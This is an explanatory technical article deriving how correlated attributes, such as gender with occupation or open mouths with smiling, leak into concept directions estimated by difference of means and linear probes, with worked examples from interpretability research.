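# Spurious correlations in concept directions from linear probes and mean differences

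## Concept directions and how they are estimated

A concept direction is a vector in the space of a neural network's activations (its internal numbers) that researchers use to represent one attribute of the input, such as whether a biography describes a nurse or whether a photograph shows a smile. They estimate it from labeled examples, usually by training a simple classifier on the activations or by subtracting the average activations of examples without the attribute from the average of those with it. Both methods pick up correlations in the examples. If most nurses in the data are women, a direction estimated for "nurse" will usually point partly toward "woman" as well, and anyone who uses it to detect, strengthen or remove the concept of nursing will also be detecting or changing gender.

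### Activations and directions

A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer takes the numbers from the layer before and computes new ones, and the list of numbers a layer computes for a given input is called an activation. A language model computes an activation at every layer for every token (a word or piece of a word), so a researcher has to choose which layer and token to use. An activation of d numbers is also a point in d-dimensional space, so inputs can be compared by the distances and directions between their activations.

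Single entries in the list rarely have a clear meaning. In their review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) note that individual neurons seem to respond to several kinds of feature at once, so researchers look at combinations of neurons. Calling a concept a direction means that switching the attribute on, with everything else fixed, moves the activation by roughly the same vector whatever the input. This idea is usually called the linear representation hypothesis. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) gives the steps from male to female and from English to Russian as examples.

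The simplest version with two attributes is an additive model:

x = m + a·u + b·v + noise

Suppose an activation is x = m + au + bv + noise, where m is a baseline that all inputs share. The target attribute a is the one the researcher wants to capture, and b is another attribute that co-occurs with it in the data. Each equals 1 when present and 0 when absent. The vectors u and v are the shifts that a and b cause, and the noise covers everything else about the input. The model assumes that the noise averages to zero for every combination of a and b. It also assumes that the two shifts add, so a female nurse's activation includes a "nurse" shift and a "female" shift but no extra shift for being both. The vectors u and v need not be perpendicular. The researcher tries to recover u from a set of activations and their labels for a.

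Real networks fit this picture only roughly. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) reports that the step from "grandfather" to "grandmother" is not parallel to the step from "guy" to "gal". It attributes this to differences in the words' associations, to second meanings (one can grandfather a regulation) and to chance variation in finite text. Other researchers have reported that networks encode some concepts nonlinearly, so no single direction captures them.

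### Two ways to estimate a direction

A linear probe is a linear classifier that takes an activation vector x and computes a score w·x + c, where w is a vector of weights and c is a constant. It predicts that the attribute is present when the score is positive. Training, typically by logistic regression, fits w and c to the labels. The points with a score of zero form a flat boundary between the two classes, and w is perpendicular to that boundary. Researchers use w as the concept direction.

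The labels often leave w underdetermined. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained probes for 148 kinds of object on the activations of an image classifier, with 50 positive and 50 negative images for each. Each activation had far more entries than each probe had images, and all 148 training sets were perfectly separable. Many boundaries then fit the labels equally well, and which one the probe learns depends on the training algorithm. The length of w also grows without limit, so only its direction is informative.

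The difference of means needs no training. The researcher averages the activations of the examples with the attribute, averages those without it, and subtracts:

d = mean of x where a = 1 − mean of x where a = 0

If the two sets differ only in the target attribute, the baseline m cancels, the noise averages out, and d approaches u. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes three versions of this method. One subtracts the activations of a single pair of prompts, another averages the differences over many pairs, and a third takes the main axis of variation among those differences. When no matched negative examples exist, a common shortcut is to subtract the average of the whole dataset, as described in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025).

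The two estimators are closely related mathematically. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (Hai and Li, 2026) considers two classes whose activations follow bell-shaped distributions with the same covariance matrix, which records how much the activations vary in each dimension and how the dimensions vary together. The best linear probe is then the difference of means multiplied by the inverse of this matrix. This probe gives less weight to dimensions in which activations vary a lot within each class. When the variation within each class is equally large in every dimension and uncorrelated between dimensions, the probe and the difference of means point the same way.

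### Reading, steering and erasing

Researchers use concept directions in three ways. To read a concept, they take the dot product of a new activation with the direction and compare the result with a threshold. To steer, they add a multiple of the direction to the activation while the network runs, x′ = x + k·d, which pushes the output toward the concept or, if k is negative, away from it. To erase a concept, they transform activations so that the concept can no longer be read from them. The simplest attempt subtracts each activation's component along the direction, which for a direction g of length one gives x′ = x − (x·g)g.

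One vector can serve several of these purposes. In *Sampling Generative Networks*, White (2016) computed a "smile vector" as a difference of means in the internal space of an image generator, then used it to add smiles to faces and, with the dot product, to detect smiles. Classifiers of this kind averaged 86% accuracy on one generator across the 40 attributes in a collection of celebrity photographs, while the best purpose-built system in White's comparison averaged 87%.

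A direction that mixes two attributes is a bigger problem for steering and erasing than for reading. Sharkey and colleagues allow that a merely correlational probe may be acceptable for reading, provided the correlation also holds in the data the probe will run on. This does not extend to steering or erasing, because adding or subtracting a mixture of u and v changes both attributes.

### From word embeddings to language models

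Concept directions became prominent through word embeddings, which assign a fixed vector to each word. Bolukbasi and colleagues used an embedding with 300 numbers per word, trained on Google News text. They computed the differences between the vectors in ten pairs of words, such as "she" and "he" or "daughter" and "son", and found that one axis accounted for most of the variation among these differences. When they projected occupations onto the "she" minus "he" direction, "homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" were at one end and "maestro", "skipper" and "philosopher" were near the other. The positions correlated at 0.51 with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotyped each occupation was. To remove the bias, they subtracted the gender component from words that should be neutral, which was an early form of concept erasure.

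Researchers working on image generators began using the same arithmetic at about the same time. In *Autoencoding beyond pixels using a learned similarity metric*, Larsen, Sønderby and colleagues (2015) computed a difference of means for each attribute in a set of 202,599 celebrity photographs. They added the resulting vectors to encoded faces to give them glasses or bangs. When the technique was still new, they warned that such a simple method would have trouble with highly correlated attributes such as heavy makeup and lipstick, and they observed that mustaches went together with the attribute "male".

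In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) estimated concept directions in trained classifiers. A user supplies examples of a concept, such as photographs of striped things, along with random photographs. A linear probe is trained to separate the two sets using the classifier's activations, and its weights become the "concept activation vector". Kim and colleagues used these vectors to measure how strongly a concept affects a prediction, such as how strongly stripes affect the prediction "zebra". When they sorted pictures of stripes by similarity to a "CEO" vector, the top three were pinstripes, which they related to the suits and ties a CEO might wear. To guard against meaningless vectors, they retrained the probe, typically 500 times, against fresh random images. This filters out vectors that arise by chance, but it does little against a correlation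 in the concept's own examples, because every run uses the same examples.

Both estimators are now routine in work on language models. Hai and Li call linear probing the standard instrument for detecting social bias in a model's internal representations. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) describes the difference of means as widely adopted and isolating a specific concept as a critical open challenge. The two sets of prompts often differ in length, syntax or answer format as well as in the intended concept, so the extracted direction may "encode artifacts rather than the intended concept" (*AutoLexSteer*, 2026).

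Sharkey and colleagues call probes "tools for a correlational analysis" and would use them only to generate hypotheses that must then be tested by intervening on the network, partly because a network may carry information it never uses. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reports a direct demonstration of this. Disabling the components that mattered only to the probe made its score collapse but left the model's output almost unchanged. Disabling those that mattered only to the output changed the generated text in every case but barely moved the probe's score. The objection that the network may not use the information would apply even to a perfect estimate of u, and correlated attributes raise the prior question of whether the estimate is of u at all.

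### Two attributes in one dataset

Biographies are the standard example. De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in Bios*, collected 397,340 online biographies of people in 28 occupations and inferred a binary gender from the pronouns. Few of the occupations are evenly split: only 14.6% of the surgeons in the test portion are women. Take "nurse" as the target attribute, with professors as the contrast, and "female" as the correlated attribute. Every biography falls into one of four cells, and the additive model gives each cell its own average activation:

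| | Male (b = 0) | Female (b = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Professor (a = 0) | m | m + v |
| Nurse (a = 1) | m + u | m + u + v |

If most nurses are women and most professors are men, the minority cells are male nurses and female professors, the two groups that don't fit the correlation. The strength of the correlation is Δ = P(b=1|a=1) − P(b=1|a=0), which in this example is the share of women among nurses minus the share of women among professors. Δ is 0 when the two attributes are independent and 1 when the minority cells are empty.

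Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues call a correlation of this kind spurious when the second feature predicts the concept without being causally necessary for it. For example, a biography is more likely to be a nurse's if its subject is a woman, but being a woman is not part of what makes someone a nurse. A spurious correlation need not be an accident or an error, and those in White's photographs have several origins. Smiling people tend to have open mouths, a physical fact that gives a Δ of about 0.52 in that collection. Women make up 65% of the smiling faces and 52% of the others, a Δ of about 0.13, which White attributes to how the photographs were sampled. A third correlation came from the labelers, who seem to have been more inclined to call dark images blurry.

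One way around the problem is to compare inputs that differ in the target attribute and, ideally, in nothing else. "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor" are a counterfactual pair for gender. Both mention the same occupation, so subtracting their activations cancels it out. Such pairs are harder to construct from longer texts. De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names and swapped pronouns and titles in biographies, but they point out that this does not produce the biography the same person would have had as a member of the other gender. In a separate test, they deleted names, pronouns and titles, and classifiers still predicted the subject's gender with 65.5% to 68.2% accuracy, where chance was 50%, which shows that the remaining words also contain information about gender.

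Without such pairs, the estimator has only the activations and their binary labels. If the data contain only male professors and female nurses, the labels for "nurse" are identical to the labels for "female", so the estimator must give the same direction for both concepts. In the additive model, the two class averages differ by u + v, and the data don't determine how to separate u from v.

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained a linear classifier to predict profession from the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model. They trained it on only male professors and female nurses, then tested it on equal numbers of all four combinations of gender and profession. Its answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time and their profession 61.9% of the time. For the worst combination, it got the profession right only 24.4% of the time, well below the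 50% expected from guessing. A classifier trained on equal numbers of all four combinations matched profession 93.0% of the time and gender 49.4% of the time. The activations therefore did contain information about profession, but the labels in the first training set didn't distinguish it from gender.

Marks and colleagues chose the extreme case because no better data are available for some tasks, for example when each class of input comes from a different source. Most datasets have at least a few examples in the minority cells, so the two label columns differ and the data contain the information needed to tell u from v. A difference of means computed from the label for a alone does not use that information.

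## How a co-occurring attribute enters the difference of means

Each average in a difference of means depends on the mix of examples in its class. Suppose 90% of the nurses in a set of biographies are women, compared with 40% of the professors. The average nurse activation then includes more of the "female" shift than the average professor activation, so subtracting one from the other leaves part of that shift. The remainder can be calculated from the additive model x = m + au + bv + noise.

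### Deriving the leak

Female nurses have an average activation of m + u + v, and male nurses have an average of m + u. The average over all nurses weights these two cells by their shares:

0.9(m + u + v) + 0.1(m + u) = m + u + 0.9v

For the professors, the same step gives 0.4(m + v) + 0.6m = m + 0.4v. Subtracting this mean from the nurses' mean cancels the baseline m and leaves u + 0.5v, so the direction for "nurse" includes half of the "female" shift.

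With any other shares, the calculation is the same:

mean of x where a = 1: m + u + P(b=1|a=1)·v

mean of x where a = 0: m + P(b=1|a=0)·v

difference of means: d = u + [P(b=1|a=1) − P(b=1|a=0)]·v = u + Δv

The term Δv is what b contributes to d. It depends on the gap between the two rates, not on how common b is overall. If 90% of the nurses and 90% of the professors were women, Δ would be 0 and d would equal u. When b is rarer among examples with the target attribute, Δ is negative and d points partly away from b.

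Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. *Multiple testing procedures under confounding* (2008) derives it for studies that compare many measurements between people with and without a trait. An unobserved third factor changes each estimated difference by the factor's effect on that measurement times the gap between the factor's averages in the two groups. An activation is also a list of measurements, so the result applies to each entry. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2025) estimates concept directions by regressing activations on the label for one concept alone, which gives the difference of means up to a scaling factor when the label has two values.

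Most datasets have more than one correlated attribute. If attributes b₁, b₂ and so on add the shifts v₁, v₂ and so on, the same averaging gives

d = u + Δ₁v₁ + Δ₂v₂ + … = u + Σ Δⱼvⱼ

where Δⱼ is the gap for attribute j. Correlations among the bⱼ themselves do not appear in the formula, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. The leaks can partly cancel, but many small ones can also add up. For example, 25 leaks at right angles to one another, each a fifth as long as u, have a combined length equal to that of u.

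Attributes often occur together in CelebA, the collection of celebrity photographs that White used. Among its 40 labeled attributes, Erogullari and colleagues found two blocks, one associated with men and one with women, and the attributes within each block tend to occur together. In *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*, Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019) wanted directions for attributes such as "young" and "heavy makeup" to test a smile detector. Smiling was correlated with several of these attributes, so they first made it equally common in images with and without each attribute. Otherwise, a direction for makeup could have changed the smile as well, and the detector's response to the smile would have been mistaken for a response to makeup.

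This precaution is only possible for attributes that someone has labeled, but the sum also includes unlabeled ones, whether or not the researcher has thought of them.

### White's smile vector

White's smile vector is a real case in which the leak was visible. White gives the share of CelebA photographs in each of the four cells:

| | Male | Not male | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 17% | 31% | 48% |
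| Not smiling | 25% | 27% | 52% |

Let a be smiling and b be male. Men make up 17/48, or 35.4%, of the smiling faces and 25/52, or 48.1%, of the others, so

Δ = 17/48 − 25/52 ≈ −0.13

(White's text says that 42% of the men and 58% of the women smile, but those figures are the shares of men and women in the whole collection. The table gives smile rates of 40% and 53%.)

The smile vector is therefore about u − 0.13v, where v is the shift from female to male. Adding it to a face adds a smile and makes the face slightly less male, and subtracting it does the reverse. White had set up an online service that automatically added smiles to images or removed them, and faces that lost their smiles also visibly took on male features.

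White fixed this by replicating examples until the data were balanced across both attributes, then recomputing the averages. For example, counting each smiling man about 1.8 times and each unsmiling man about 1.08 times would make both classes half male. Δ would then be 0, so the male shift would cancel. In White's comparison, removing a smile with the corrected vector no longer made the face look more male.

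Open mouths have a much stronger correlation with smiling. In 36% of the photographs the person is smiling with an open mouth, and in 12% the person has an open mouth but no smile. This gives

Δ = 36/48 − 12/52 ≈ 0.52

so the uncorrected smile vector also includes about half of the shift that opens a mouth. The leak is equally large in the other direction. Smiling faces and open mouths each make up 48% of the collection, so a difference of means for "mouth open" includes about 0.52 of the smile shift. The formula makes no distinction between a physical correlation like this one and a product of sampling. Balancing the data again gave White separate vectors, which could open a mouth without adding a smile or add a smile with the mouth closed.

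Replacing the photographs with generated images doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. Chai, Wulff and Isola (2021), in *Using Latent Space Regression to Analyze and Leverage Compositionality in GANs*, ran automatic attribute detectors on a high-resolution version of CelebA and on faces from a generator trained on it. The detectors overestimated smiling, but they found fewer smiles among men than among women in both sets. A smile vector computed from the generated faces would therefore point partly toward female faces, as would one computed from the photographs.

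Prompts written by a language model can introduce the same fault. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) describes an age direction computed from prompts that mostly contrasted young women with old men. Using this direction to make a person in an image older also changed the person's gender. If every pair contrasted a young woman with an old man, Δ would be 1 and the direction would include the whole gender shift.

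### Why a weak correlation can produce a large leak

White's Δ of −0.13 is fairly small, yet the change in gender was easy to see. The length of the leak is the size of Δ times the length of v, so a weak correlation with a strongly represented attribute can produce a longer leak than a strong correlation with a weakly represented one.

Suppose u has length 1, v has length 5 and is perpendicular to u, and Δ is 0.3. The leak then has length 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, and the whole vector has length √(1² + 1.5²) ≈ 1.80. Its cosine similarity is 1/1.80 ≈ 0.55 with u and 1.5/1.80 ≈ 0.83 with v. The researcher would label this direction with the target attribute even though it points more toward the correlated one.

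For perpendicular u and v, the cosine between the estimated direction and u is 1/√(1 + (Δr)²), where r is the length of v divided by the length of u:

| Length of v relative to u | Δ = 0.1 | Δ = 0.3 | Δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | above 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.20 |

If the shifts u and v are equally long, even a Δ of 0.5 does limited damage, because the leak is only half as long as the signal. If v is ten times as long as u, a Δ of 0.1 is enough to make the leak as long as the signal. Scaling the vector when steering doesn't improve this ratio, because it scales both parts equally.

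Such differences in length occur in trained networks, even between attributes that the network handles equally well. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to report two unrelated features of a list of zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of one entry, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other entries was odd. The networks reported both perfectly on new inputs, but the easy feature accounted for far more of the variation in the last layer before the output. Training on the hard feature first narrowed this gap but did not close it. Features more common in the training data also tended to be more strongly represented, although some combinations of network and task weakened or reversed these patterns.

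*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a network of this kind, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the activations and the hard one around 5%. Variance grows with the square of the shift's length, so if each feature is present in half of the inputs, the easy feature's shift is about √10, or 3.2, times as long. With a Δ of 0.3, a difference of means for the hard feature would then include a leak almost as long as the signal, while a difference of means for the easy feature would barely be affected. The leak is therefore largest, relative to the signal, for subtle targets that correlate with simple attributes.

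In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced a large leak in a language model. They took ten concepts from a steering benchmark and sorted the example instructions into five topic groups. They built two datasets of equal size, one with the natural mix of topics and one with about 90% of its examples from a single topic. For each concept, they computed a variant of the difference of means by subtracting the average of all the class means from the concept's own mean.

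With the skewed data, the resulting vector had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction, close to the 0.83 in the example with lengths 1 and 5. Its topic component was therefore about 1.6 times as long as the rest of the vector. The steering score, which combines how well the text expresses the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently, fell from 0.565 to 0.306. Removing the topic component from the vector raised the score to 0.583, so the leak seems to account for the loss. However, the researchers had formed the topic groups by clustering activations, which favors topics with large differences between them. An arbitrary nuisance attribute might have a shorter shift and do less harm.

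### Why more data does not remove the leak

An estimate can be wrong because the sample was unusual or because the method estimates the wrong quantity. More data reduces only the first kind of error. The Δv term is an error of the second kind. As the dataset grows, the difference of means approaches u + Δv, where Δ is a property of the population that the examples come from.

Chance also adds some leakage in small samples. Suppose half of the population has b, and b is uncorrelated with a. With 50 examples in each class, the observed rates of b will typically differ by about 0.1. If v has length 5, the resulting leak has length 0.5. With 5,000 examples in each class, the typical difference falls to 0.01 and the leak to 0.05. But if the population's Δ is 0.3, the leak has length 1.5 at either sample size, plus or minus these chance errors.

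Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, studied Kim and colleagues' set-up, which compares a fixed set of concept examples, often about 50, with N randomly chosen inputs. They proved that the variance of the estimated direction falls in proportion to 1/N, both for the difference of means and for several kinds of linear probe. Experiments on images, text, tables and image-text models agreed with this. They recommend the difference of means with as large an N as possible when a stable direction is the goal.

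As N grows, the direction converges to a fixed limit that still includes any leak. If 20 of 50 photographs of striped things show red objects, and red objects appear in 10% of the random pool, the limit for "striped" includes 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 of the shift for "red". Repeating the estimate with new random images, as Kim and colleagues did, would not reveal the leak. To reduce it, a researcher has to change the mix of examples or use the labels for b.

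### What the derivation assumes

The derivation holds only if the noise has the same average in both classes. We can meet this condition by counting anything that differs on average between the classes as another correlated attribute. For example, if the professors' biographies are longer on average than the nurses', length adds its own term to the sum, with the difference in average length in place of Δⱼ.

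Additivity is a stronger assumption. Suppose that being both a nurse and female shifts the activation by a further vector w, beyond u and v. Repeating the calculation gives

d = u + Δv + P(b=1|a=1)·w

In the example where 90% of the nurses are women, the difference of means is u + 0.5v + 0.9w. Making women equally common in both classes removes the v term but leaves some of w. If both classes are half female, the difference is u + 0.5w, the average of the "nurse" shift for men (u) and for women (u + w). Because these shifts differ, no single vector is the correct direction for everyone, and the estimate depends on the proportion of women even when Δ is 0.

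Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, tested additivity in widely used image encoders. They took sets of images that vary systematically in attributes such as shape, size and position, and tried to reconstruct each activation as a sum of one vector per attribute value. After they rescaled the activations to keep a few large dimensions from dominating the result, the sums explained 40% to 60% of the variance, compared with 12% to 42% in a random baseline. The additive model therefore describes these encoders only partly, and u + Δv is an approximation. A co-occurring attribute can still affect the difference of means without additivity, because a class average changes with the mix of examples in the class.

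### When the true directions overlap

The formula d = u + Δv still holds if the true directions u and v are not orthogonal, but the cosines in the table above change. With the same lengths and the same Δ of 0.3, a cosine of 0.5 between u and v raises the estimated direction's cosine with u from 0.55 to 0.80, although the leak is still 0.3v. If u and v have a cosine of −0.5, the estimated direction's cosine with u is only 0.19.

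Overlap also makes it harder to recognize a leak from the estimated directions alone. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) call a concept vector entangled if it also represents a second concept, as when a vector for "striped" also encodes "red". Researchers often check for this by computing the cosine between the two estimated directions. Erogullari and colleagues did so for the CelebA attributes and found a pattern similar to that of how often the attributes occur together. "Smiling", "high cheekbones" and "mouth slightly open" frequently co-occur and had very similar vectors, while "mustache" and "makeup" rarely co-occur and their vectors pointed in opposing directions.

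The formula would produce this even if the true directions were all perpendicular. If u has length 1, v has length 5, and the gap is 0.3 in both directions, the estimates are u + 0.3v for the target and v + 0.3u for the correlated attribute. Their cosine is 0.86, nearly all of it due to the 0.3v term in the target's estimate. Two attributes that both correlate with a third will also get similar vectors. Beards and neckties are both more common in pictures of men, so both estimates include some of the "male" shift.

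A network can also place related concepts in similar directions, in which case a high cosine is accurate. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to compress and then reconstruct a list of the words in a Wikipedia passage. Each word's direction is a column of the network's weights, so the researchers could read it directly instead of estimating it from labeled examples. Words that often appear together, such as "Christmas" and "December", had overlapping directions. This overlap lets the network use "December" as evidence for "Christmas" and helps it fit many words into few dimensions. The overlap was strongest when the compression was tight or when training penalized large weights. No two of the twelve months had perpendicular directions, yet a linear decoder could recover the months almost perfectly.

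A correlation in a network's training data can therefore create a true overlap between u and v, while a correlation in the researcher's labeled examples creates a leak. Both make the estimated directions more similar, and the two datasets often share correlations. The similarity between "smiling" and "mouth slightly open" in CelebA could easily come from both.

To separate the two explanations, one can estimate the directions from data in which a and b are independent, so that the leak disappears and any true overlap remains. Uselis and colleagues used image sets that have this property because they contain every combination of attribute values. Directions for different attributes had an average cosine of about 0.09 to 0.12 in the trained encoders, compared with 0.32 in an untrained one. These attributes, such as an object's shape and position, are largely unrelated, so pairs like smiles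 and open mouths could still have a larger true overlap.

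## Why trained probes also rely on the co-occurring attribute

A linear probe trained on the same examples usually has a smaller leak than the difference of means, because its weights depend on how much activations vary within each class as well as on how the class averages differ. If some nurses are men, the nurses' activations vary along v, and a large weight on v would scatter their scores widely. Training therefore reduces the weight on v, but rarely to zero. The remaining leak depends on the strength of the correlation, the noise in the activations and the training procedure.

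### The leak in a discriminant probe

Hai and Li's formula for the best probe on two bell-shaped classes makes it possible to calculate the leak:

w ∝ Σ⁻¹d

where ∝ means "points in the same direction as", d is the difference of means, and Σ is the within-class covariance matrix, computed after subtracting from each activation the mean of its own class. Statisticians know this method as linear discriminant analysis. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), a study of how language models represent true and false statements, includes a proof that logistic regression finds the same direction when it has unlimited data and the classes have equal covariances.

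Suppose a and b are each present in half of the examples and have correlation ρ. Then women make up (1+ρ)/2 of the nurses and (1−ρ)/2 of the professors, so Δ = ρ and d = u + ρv. Suppose also that u and v are perpendicular and the noise has variance σ² in every direction.

Within a class, a is constant, so the variance along u is just σ². The variance along v is larger because each class contains both men and women. If a share p of a class has b, this adds p(1−p)|v|², where |v| is the length of v. For both classes that comes to (1−ρ²)|v|²/4:

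variance along u: σ²

variance along v: σ² + (1−ρ²)|v|²/4

Multiplying d by Σ⁻¹ divides each part of it by the variance in that direction. After rescaling so that u has a weight of 1, the probe is

w ∝ u + [ρσ² / (σ² + (1−ρ²)|v|²/4)]·v

The difference of means gives v a weight of ρ. The probe multiplies this by the share of the variance along v that is noise. With σ = 1, |v| = 5 and ρ = 0.5, the total variance along v is 5.69, so the weight falls from 0.5 to 0.5/5.69 ≈ 0.09. The table shows other correlations, with cosines for a u of length 1:

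| ρ | Minority share of each class | Weight on v, difference of means | Weight on v, probe | Cosine with u, difference of means | Cosine with u, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 35% | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.37 | 0.92 |
| 0.9 | 5% | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| 0.99 | 0.5% | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The two methods converge because the probe's advantage comes entirely from the minority cells (male nurses and female professors), which create the extra variance along v. As ρ approaches 1, these cells empty, the variance along v falls to σ², and the training data contains no evidence that v is less reliable than u. Small datasets reach this point at lower ρ. At ρ = 0.9, a set of 50 nurses includes two or three men, and the probe's estimate of the variance along v depends heavily on those few men.

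The formula is exact for a least-squares probe, which fits the labels by linear regression. For logistic regression it is approximate here, because each class forms two clusters, men and women, instead of a single bell shape.

### A small weight can still have a large effect on the score

A probe's score depends on how far v moves the activation as well as on the probe's weight on v, so even a weight of 0.09 can have a large effect. In this example, switching on b (gender) changes the score by w·v = 0.09 × 25 ≈ 2.2, while switching on a (profession) changes it by w·u = 1. The probe therefore responds more than twice as strongly to gender as to profession, even though its direction has a cosine of 0.92 with the true one. For the difference of means, the ratio is 12.5 to 1.

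Relying on b is sensible if the only goal is accuracy on similar data. The noise in the example is as large as u, so profession is hard to read directly, and gender is useful evidence. With less noise, the probe relies less on gender. At σ = 0.2, switching b on changes the score by about 0.11, compared with 1 for switching a on.

In the difference of means, the leak has length ρ|v|, so it grows without limit as v gets longer. In the probe, a longer v also adds variance, which limits the leak. At ρ = 0.5 and σ = 1, the probe's leak reaches a maximum length of 0.58 when |v| is about 2.3, then shrinks. When |v| is 10, its length is 0.25, compared with 5 for the difference of means. The effect of b on the probe's score instead levels off at about 2.7 times the effect of a.

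### Regularization moves the probe back toward the difference of means

The discriminant formula requires inverting Σ, which is impossible when the activations have more dimensions than there are examples, as in Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues' experiment. Researchers usually deal with this by penalizing large weights. Ridge regression, a standard method of this kind, adds a penalty proportional to the squared length of w. The solution then points along

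w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹d

where λ is the strength of the penalty and I is the identity matrix. Adding λI has the same effect on the weights as adding noise of variance λ in every direction. In the formula for the leak, σ² + λ replaces σ²:

weight on v = ρ(σ² + λ) / (σ² + λ + (1−ρ²)|v|²/4)

When λ is much larger than the variance that b creates, that variance hardly affects the result and the weight approaches ρ. In the example with ρ = 0.5, the weight on v is 0.09 without a penalty, 0.15 at λ = 1, 0.35 at λ = 10 and 0.48 at λ = 100. A heavily regularized probe is therefore almost the same vector as the difference of means and has almost the same leak.

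Stopping training early has a similar effect. If logistic regression starts from zero weights and the classes are the same size, the first step of gradient descent moves w exactly along the difference of means. Later steps adjust for the variation within each class. Two directions reported as "linear probes" may therefore have quite different leaks, depending on the penalty and the length of training.

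### Reliance without any gain in accuracy

The discriminant probe uses gender because gender improves its predictions. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe can use a correlated attribute even when the target's own features separate the classes perfectly.

Their Lemma 3.1 concerns maximum-margin probes. Such a probe uses the boundary that is as far as possible from the nearest training example. That distance is the margin, and the examples at that distance are the margin points. Support vector machines work this way. Logistic regression without a penalty also converges to the maximum-margin direction if the classes are perfectly separable and training continues indefinitely.

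The lemma makes three main assumptions, stated here with a as the attribute being probed:

- The features of a and those of the correlated attribute occupy separate coordinates of the activation, so the two are already disentangled.
- The features of a separate the two classes perfectly on their own.
- Take the best probe that uses only the features of a. For the margin points of this clean probe, the correlated features also separate the two classes.

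The activations are also fixed and centered at zero. Under these conditions, the maximum-margin probe gives the correlated features a nonzero weight. The third assumption applies only to the margin points, so the correlated attribute can be a poor predictor for all other examples.

A picture in two dimensions shows why. Let the horizontal axis be the profession feature, with nurses on the right and professors on the left, and let the vertical axis be the gender feature, with women above and men below. There are four people:

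| | Profession feature | Gender feature |
|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | 1 | 1 |
| Male professor | −1 | −1 |
| Male nurse | 3 | −1 |
| Female professor | −3 | 1 |

A vertical boundary through the middle uses only profession and classifies everyone correctly. Its margin is 1, because the closest people, the female nurse and the male professor, are each one unit away. Rotating the boundary so that its upper end tilts to the left moves it away from these two people and closer to the male nurse and the female professor, who start farther away. After a rotation of 45 degrees, all four people are √2 ≈ 1.41 units away, which is the largest possible margin. Accuracy is still 100%, but the probe now weights gender and profession equally.

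In this example, each cell has one person, so Δ is 0 and the difference of means points along the profession axis with no leak. The probe still leaks because the people closest to the boundary happen to fit the stereotype. A correlation in the data makes that more likely. With 1,000 female nurses and 10 male nurses, the nurse who looks most like a professor will almost always be a woman, because there are more women to choose from.

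The proof follows the same steps as the rotation. Scale the clean probe so that its margin points have a score of 1, counting scores as positive when the example is on the correct side. Then mix in a little of the correlated features while keeping the weight vector's length the same:

new score = α·(clean score) + √(1−α²)·|w|·β

Here |w| is the length of the clean probe's weight vector, α is slightly less than 1, and β measures how far the example's correlated features lie on the correct side. The third assumption lets us choose the new direction so that β is positive for every margin point. These points lose 1−α from the first term and gain an amount proportional to √(1−α²) from the second. For α = 0.99, the loss is 0.01 and the square root is 0.14, and the gain exceeds the loss whenever α is close enough to 1. All other examples already had scores above 1, and a small enough rotation keeps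 them there. The smallest score is now greater than 1, so the clean probe did not have the largest possible margin.

Kumar and colleagues also proved that, when a single number represents the target attribute, the probe uses the correlated features only if the third assumption holds. Adding one male nurse at (1, −1) to the picture would break that assumption, because rotating the boundary would bring it closer to that point. The vertical boundary would then be the best one, and the probe would no longer use the correlated feature.

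The lemma doesn't bound the size of the leak, which could be tiny or, as in the picture, as large as the signal. It also doesn't cover probes with a strong penalty or short training. But perfect separation is common for probes with small training sets like those of Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues. High accuracy on such a dataset is not evidence that the probe uses only the target's features.

### Weights and patterns

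A probe's weights can also differ from the true direction when nothing else correlates with the label. Neuroscientists ran into this problem when they trained classifiers on brain recordings and read the weights as a map of where a mental process takes place. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give an example with two sensors. The first records the signal plus interference from the heartbeat, and the second records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal exactly, so the best weights are (1, −1). The second sensor gets as large a weight, in absolute value, as the first, although it records none of the signal.

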